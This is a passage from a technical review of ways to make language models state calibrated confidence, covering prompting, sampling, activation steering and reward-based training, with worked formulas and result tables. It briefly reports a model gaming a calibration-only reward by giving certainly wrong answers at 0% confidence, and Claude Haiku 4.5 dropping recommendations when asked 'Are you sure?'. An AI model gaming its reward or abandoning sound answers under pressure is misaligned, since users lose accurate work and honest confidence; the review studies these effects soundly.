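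Tsui's test contains only wrong answers, so it can't show how many right answers "Wait" would turn wrong. By the rule for self-review, a model that is right 90% of the time and fixes 80% of its errors, as in the school maths test, can break up to 8.9% of its right answers without losing accuracy. But those errors were planted, and when small models saw their own real errors in the user's message, they fixed about 10% at best. If "Wait" did no better on real errors, the limit would fall to 1.1%. In the pricing study, "Are you sure?" often led Claude Haiku 4.5 to drop its recommendation, which gives some reason to think that "Wait" could break more right answers than that.

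Tsui didn't ask the models for their confidence, so the result doesn't show whether "Wait" affects calibration either. Using "Wait" this way also requires the user to write it into the model's turn and have the model continue from there, which most commercial models don't support.

### Using several samples or prompts

When a model's stated confidence barely varies, agreement between its repeated answers can be used instead, but this doesn't reliably improve calibration. In the JudgeBench tests, using agreement among ten samples made DeepSeek-R1 better calibrated but Claude Sonnet 4 much worse.

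A sample of ten is also small. If a model would give a certain answer 70% of the time, its share among ten samples has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{10}} \approx 0.145$$

so it will often come out at 60% or 80%. Cutting this error in half takes 40 samples, at four times the cost.

A related method, SteerConf, asks for confidence several times with prompts that range from cautious to confident, then combines the scores. Miao and Ungar compared it with their own remedy on maths problems. SteerConf lowered ECE for Mistral 7B from 0.351 to 0.243 and for Qwen2.5 7B from 0.360 to 0.195, but raised it for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.149 to 0.463. The Brier score got worse for all three models. Mistral's average error on a question fell from 40 to 29 points, so its Brier score, which weights large errors more heavily, must have got worse because some errors grew. Qwen's average error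 rose from 37 to 41 points even though its ECE fell. An independent test would be more convincing, since researchers have less reason to get the best out of a method that competes with their own.

### Steering the model's activations

*Steering* means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations as it writes. Miao and Ungar's remedy steers each question by a different amount:

1. They fit their probe that predicts the model's success rate on a question.
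2. On a separate set of questions, they try 41 steering strengths and record the average confidence that each one produces.
3. For a new question, they read the probe's prediction, look up the strength that should produce that confidence, and apply it while the model states its confidence.

The model solves the problem in a separate run, so steering can't affect its answer.

| | ECE, unsteered | ECE, steered | Brier score, unsteered | Brier score, best uniform shift | Brier score, steered |
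|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.062 or more | 0.024 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 0.159 | 0.036 or more | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 0.167 | 0.037 or more | 0.035 |

The Brier scores here are much lower than elsewhere because Miao and Ungar compared the average of 50 confidence ratings with the success rate on each question, which removes the luck in a single answer. The paper reports no AUROC, but its figures limit how much of the gain could come from lowering every confidence rating by the same amount. Such a shift can reduce the Brier score by at most the square of the average gap between confidence and success rate, and that gap can't be larger than the ECE. For Llama, a shift would therefore leave a Brier score of at least 0.084 − 0.149² = 0.062. Steering brought the score far below this limit for Llama, clearly below the corresponding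 limit for Mistral and barely below it for Qwen.

The information behind this improvement comes from the probe. Anyone who can steer the model can also show the user the probe's prediction directly, without steering or collecting the 50 extra ratings per question. Steering is useful only if the model has to express the confidence in its own words.

Zhao and colleagues had located components that raise stated confidence. They adjusted the ten most important ones without needing a prediction for each question. They either replaced the components' activations with a fixed average or steered them by moving them part of the way in a fixed direction. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, steering lowered ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen2.5 3B at the best strength, and from 0.647 to 0.068 for Qwen2.5 7B. Replacing the activations lowered ECE from 0.570 to 0.018 for Llama 3.2 3B.

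These are the best results from several settings, but choosing the best strength doesn't explain the improvement. For Qwen2.5 3B, every strength from 0.3 to 0.8 gave an ECE of 0.245 or less.

Replacing Llama's activations gave the lowest ECE, but a moderate steering strength gave a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161) despite its higher ECE of 0.063. Replacing the activations lowered average confidence, but it probably also removed some useful differences in confidence between answers.

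Steering can also increase self-correction. When Tsui subtracted the conversational-role direction, Llama 3.1 8B fixed 31.4% of its own errors in school maths, up from 1.9%, and Qwen2.5 7B fixed 60.8%, up from 19.0%. Both models fixed a much larger share when the errors were in the user's turn (65.2% and 89.5%).

### The remedies compared

The debate rows below give the average closing bet minus 50, and the remaining calibration figures are ECE unless the table says otherwise.

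| Remedy | Models tested | Change in calibration | Change in discrimination | Cost and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.42 → 0.01, with no separate test tasks mentioned | None, since the order stays the same | Graded answers from similar tasks |
| Bug-finding prompt | GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.42 → 0.30, 0.66 → 0.53, 0.37 → 0.24 | AUROC 0.58 → 0.55, 0.51 → 0.57, 0.55 → 0.64; no significant gain | 2.3 times the cost of an ordinary review |
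| Considering defeat | Ten models from early 2025 or before | 25 → 20 points | Not measured | A longer prompt |
| Change of perspective | The same ten | 25 → 27 points | Not measured | A longer prompt |
| Supposedly stronger opponent | The same ten | 25 → 21 points | Not measured | A false statement in the prompt |
| Answer in the user's turn | Six open models; GPT-5.2 | Stated percentage: 0.61 → 0.43; down by 0.09 for GPT-5.2 | No AUROC reported | One extra message |
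| Confidence before the answer (AFCE) | Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Significantly less overconfidence | Scores respond more to difficulty | One extra prompt |
| Adding "Wait" | 14 open models | Not measured; blind spot down by 89.3% | Not measured; effect on right answers unknown | Ability to write in the model's turn |
| Agreement of ten samples | DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 as judges | 0.12 → 0.07, 0.18 → 0.35 | Can't reveal errors that recur every time | Ten times the cost of one answer |
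| Probe and steering | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.15 → 0.04, 0.35 → 0.03, 0.36 → 0.11 | More than a uniform shift, though barely for Qwen | Weights, graded questions and 50 attempts at each |
| Altering ten components | Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.49 → 0.11, 0.57 → 0.02 | Unclear from ECE and Brier scores | Weights and a small set of graded errors |

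## Trials of training models to report calibrated confidence

Training can change how a model arrives at the confidence it states, whereas prompts and formulas adjust the confidence stated by a finished model. Several groups have tried such training on open models, mostly of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Most use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many questions, gets a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that earned high rewards.

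### A reward that depends on the stated confidence

Reasoning models are usually trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward doesn't depend on the confidence the model states, so it doesn't train the model to state its confidence accurately.

The fix that Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested is to subtract the squared gap between the stated confidence *q* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

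$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

The expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

which is highest when *q* equals *p*. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.9975 | −0.9025 | 0.2375 |

Exaggerating earns slightly more when the answer is right and loses much more when it is wrong.

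The formula also rewards the model for choosing its best answer, because the highest expected reward is *p*², which grows with *p*. Without the first term, the best strategy would be to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues tried this calibration-only reward on a model that had already learned to answer the questions. Its accuracy fell to 0%, and its ECE was a perfect 0.

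Some other penalties that reward honest probabilities have a milder version of this problem. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the squared gap, the expected reward for an honest answer is

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

which is negative when *p* is below about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so it would be the better choice. In a guessing game with five options, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave an invalid answer nearly every time, while one trained with the squared gap got 34.4% right. The logarithmic penalty caused no such collapse on ordinary factual questions, where accuracy was 59.5%.

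### What the calibration reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often lack the facts it needed. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence score.

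The table compares it with the same model trained for correctness alone. The third row adds a second 7-billion-parameter model, trained to predict whether the first one's answers were right. The last three columns are averages over six question sets not used in training.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar ECE | Unfamiliar AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
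| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy. The model trained only for correctness reported nearly 100% confidence in everything, although it had never written a confidence score during training, so its high confidence was a side effect of that training. When asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, both models named the wrong person. The correctness-only model reported 100% confidence, while the model trained with the calibration reward wrote that the person it had named was not well known in the field and reported 25%.

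Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. On HotpotQA, the calibration-trained model had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis, while the correctness-only model still had an ECE of 0.34 when asked to write one. A different reward, which gave half a point for "I don't know", also left a large error of 0.31, probably because it only teaches a model whether its chance of being right is above one half.

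The results on unfamiliar tasks are more mixed than the average suggests. The next table gives accuracy and Brier scores for the model trained with the calibration reward, and the last column is calculated from the model's accuracy.

| | Accuracy | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, calibration reward | Brier score | Brier score if confidence always equalled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
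| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| GPQA (difficult science) | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

The model's confidence was clearly better than assigning every answer the same well-chosen confidence only on TriviaQA. On CommonsenseQA, the training had made the model underconfident. Since 91.3% of the answers were right, overconfidence could account for at most 9 of the 30 points of calibration error. On SimpleQA, the model was still overconfident by at least 20 points.

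The AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.74 on all six sets, so the model's confidence tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Its overall level of confidence didn't carry over to the new tasks, but a user with some graded answers from a new task could correct that by rescaling the confidence scores.

The method also worked on other models and subjects, though less consistently. After training on 15,000 maths problems, Qwen2.5 7B had an ECE of 0.10 on maths, compared with 0.26 when training rewarded correctness alone. For Qwen3 8B on HotpotQA, the calibration reward lowered ECE only from 0.36 to 0.23. Damani and colleagues also added up the confidence a model stated for each of its different answers to the same question. The total was close to 100% on HotpotQA but still exceeded 100% on unfamiliar tasks.

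### Correcting the reward model, or the confidence tokens

An earlier method changed the preference training that may reward confident wording. According to Damani and colleagues, Leng and colleagues included stated confidence scores in the reward model's training in 2024. The reward model could then learn to favor high confidence only when the answer is good, instead of rewarding it regardless of quality. But it still learns from preferences between answers, which don't require answers given with 80% confidence to be correct 80% of the time.

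Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, kept the squared gap but did without reinforcement learning. After the model has answered, their method reads the probability $\pi_i$ that it gives to each whole percentage *i* from 0 to 100, and computes

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{i=0}^{100} \pi_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Suppose the model's answer is wrong, and it gave a probability of 0.7 to writing "90" as its confidence and 0.3 to writing "50". The loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.642, and training shifts probability towards lower numbers. Over many questions, the loss is smallest when the model always writes the percentage closest to its true chance of being right. The loss applies only to the number that follows a given answer, so training doesn't reward the model for switching to a worse answer.

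They trained three models on HotpotQA. The last two columns average the paper's ECE results on GSM8K, TriviaQA, StrategyQA (questions that need unstated steps of reasoning) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

| | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | Four other sets, before | Four other sets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
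| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

Here too, the gains shrank on unfamiliar tasks. Qwen improved much less than the other two models even on new questions from HotpotQA, so a loss that is smallest when the stated confidence is correct doesn't guarantee that training will produce correct confidence. The training also improved how well the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones when Li and colleagues asked for "high", "medium" or "low" instead of a percentage.

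### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that a single combined reward makes models worse at reasoning. Right answers tend to carry slightly higher confidence than wrong ones, so an update that makes right answers more likely also raises average confidence, whereas calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering it. However, their proof leaves out the rise in accuracy, which by itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. The proof also concerns the direction of each training step, so it doesn't contradict the derivation above, which shows that the goals of accuracy and calibration don't conflict once training has reached the best policy.

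Their method, DCPO, applies a correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and a confidence reward only to the confidence score tokens. On five sets of maths problems, Qwen3 8B trained with DCPO was 60.8% accurate, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.128. With Damani and colleagues' combined reward, it was 56.5% accurate, with an ECE of 0.139. Separating the rewards therefore improved accuracy much more than calibration. Some of the difference between the methods comes from the AIME competition, which has only 30 problems a year.

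*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, an independent comparison that also trained Qwen3 8B on maths, did not find the loss of accuracy. Accuracy was 65.3% with the combined reward, 64.7% with DCPO and 64.2% with a correctness reward alone. Whether the combined reward harms reasoning may therefore depend on details of the training.

DCPO's confidence reward has a weakness of its own, because it uses the absolute gap and not the squared one. The model answers each question several times, and the target for each answer is a mixture of the share of those attempts that were right and whether this answer was right. Suppose 60% of the attempts are right and the mixture is half and half. The target is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.8 for right answers and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for wrong ones. If the model can't tell which of its answers are right, its average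 absolute gap is

$$0.6 \times |q - 0.8| + 0.4 \times |q - 0.3|$$

The average gap is 0.24 at *q* = 0.6 but only 0.20 at *q* = 0.8, so the reward favors overconfidence. The average squared gap would be smallest at *q* = 0.6. Ma and colleagues also tried using only the share of right attempts as the target, which removes most of this problem in theory, but the ECE rose to 0.209. The problem may therefore matter less in practice than including information about individual answers in the target.

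### Confidence values that the model never tries

A more general limitation of reinforcement learning is that a model learns only from the outputs it produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* measured the confidence that three open models stated before such training, a distribution it calls the *confidence prior*. The models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, and their confidence was mostly high even when their answers were wrong.

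If the model writes value *i* with probability $\pi_i$, the pressure to write it more often is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar{u})$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for that value and $\bar{u}$ is the average over all the values the model might write. Take a question that the model has a 20% chance of getting right, and suppose it writes either 90% or 20%. The confidence part of the reward is −0.65 on average for the first and −0.16 for the second. If the model writes 20% half the time, the pressure towards it is 0.5 × 0.245 = 0.12. If it writes 20% only once in a hundred attempts, the pressure is 0.01 × 0.485 = 0.005, about 25 times weaker, even though the number it usually writes is far too high.

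The researchers saw the effect in Qwen3 8B after training with Damani and colleagues' reward. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of maths problems than on an easier set, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. The paper also says the model's discrimination did not improve during this training. The results don't fully support that, because AUROC on maths rose from 0.72 to 0.82.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, prepares the model before reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 answers to each question and replace the confidence reported in each with a half-and-half mixture like the one described above. They then train the model on equal numbers of examples for every confidence value, and it learns to imitate the reasoning only when the answer is right. The table shows three of the five methods they combined with CalibSFT. Each cell gives the result without CalibSFT, then with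 it. One of the methods, ReDoubt, first trains the model to reason, then trains only its confidence.

| | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, general questions | AUROC, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues' reward | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.31 → 0.18 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| DCPO | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.32 → 0.17 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| ReDoubt | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.70 → 0.74 |

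Average accuracy also rose slightly for all five methods. The models trained only on maths, so the general questions were unfamiliar, and ECE on them was still large, at 0.17 or more. The preparation isn't enough by itself, because without reinforcement learning it lowered ECE on the general questions from 0.47 to 0.25 but also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61.

### A planned experiment that failed

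*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state, in a single attempt, a confidence that reflected its accuracy over ten attempts. The plan, published in advance, was to sample ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set the target confidence by how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The targets therefore depended on the answer key as well as the model's consistency.

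The plan kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers. This removed nearly all the low-confidence examples. After training, AUROC on new questions had fallen from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The result was negative by the rules set in advance.

The researcher then trained the model on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. In a control run with the same confidence targets shuffled among the questions, AUROC was 0.501, so the model had learned more than a new format. But it now reported almost nothing except 5% and 95% confidence, each for about half its answers. The answers given 5% were right 22.3% of the time, and those given 95% were right 77.1% of the time, so its confidence was about 18 points too low in the first group and about 18 points too high in the second. These errors cancelled out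 in the average. Mean confidence was about 50%, almost exactly the model's accuracy, so the model is not overconfident if overconfidence is defined as mean confidence minus accuracy.

The revised training is good evidence that confidence training needs examples of low confidence, which fits the finding about confidence priors. It is weaker evidence that the method works, because the researcher chose the change after seeing the first attempt fail and tested it on one small model in a single run. Accuracy was also 7.5 points lower than before training. It had fallen by about the same amount in the first attempt, so learning from wrong answers can't fully explain the drop.

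The paper compares the 0.774 with an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples, and attributes the difference to compressing them into one statement. That comparison overstates the samples' advantage, because their score counts how many of them were right, which a user without the answers could not know.

### Training on corrected errors

Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of corrected reasoning, which reduced the model's self-correction blind spot by an average of 76.0%. The table shows the individual results.

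| | Blind spot, before | Blind spot, after | Own errors fixed, after | User's errors fixed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 83% | 9% | 62% | 68% |
| School maths | 97% | 35% | 36% | 56% |
| Harder maths | 89% | 21% | 23% | 30% |

On school maths, the model had fixed only 1.9% of its own errors before training, so the gain is large. However, the blind spot shrank partly because the share of the user's errors that the model fixed fell from 65% to 56%, which narrowed the gap between the two rates. Had that share stayed at 65%, the blind spot would be 44%.

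This training teaches the model to catch errors. The examples don't teach it what confidence to state, and Tsui graded only its final answers. A model that catches more errors does become less overconfident, simply because its accuracy rises. If it states 95% confidence throughout and its accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, its overconfidence falls from 25 percentage points to 15. But its AUROC is still 0.5, so its stated confidence doesn't help a user find the 20% of answers that are still wrong.

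### Confidence after an objection

The calibration results in these trials all concern a model's confidence in unchallenged answers. The reward also applied only to those answers, so the derivation doesn't guarantee anything about the confidence a model will state after a user objects. Zhu and colleagues did put models with calibration training into debates where they could revise their answers, but the gains they reported were in the answers, so it is unclear whether the models' confidence stayed calibrated as they read one another's arguments.

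The trials come from universities, research institutes and independent researchers. They don't show whether the developers of leading commercial models use a calibration reward, or whether such a reward would work as well on much larger models.

The same formula could train a model's bets in an assigned-side debate, with *y* set to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Two copies of a model would then score highest by stating probabilities that average 50%. But a judge would decide the winner, so the model would learn to predict the judge's verdicts, including the mistaken ones.
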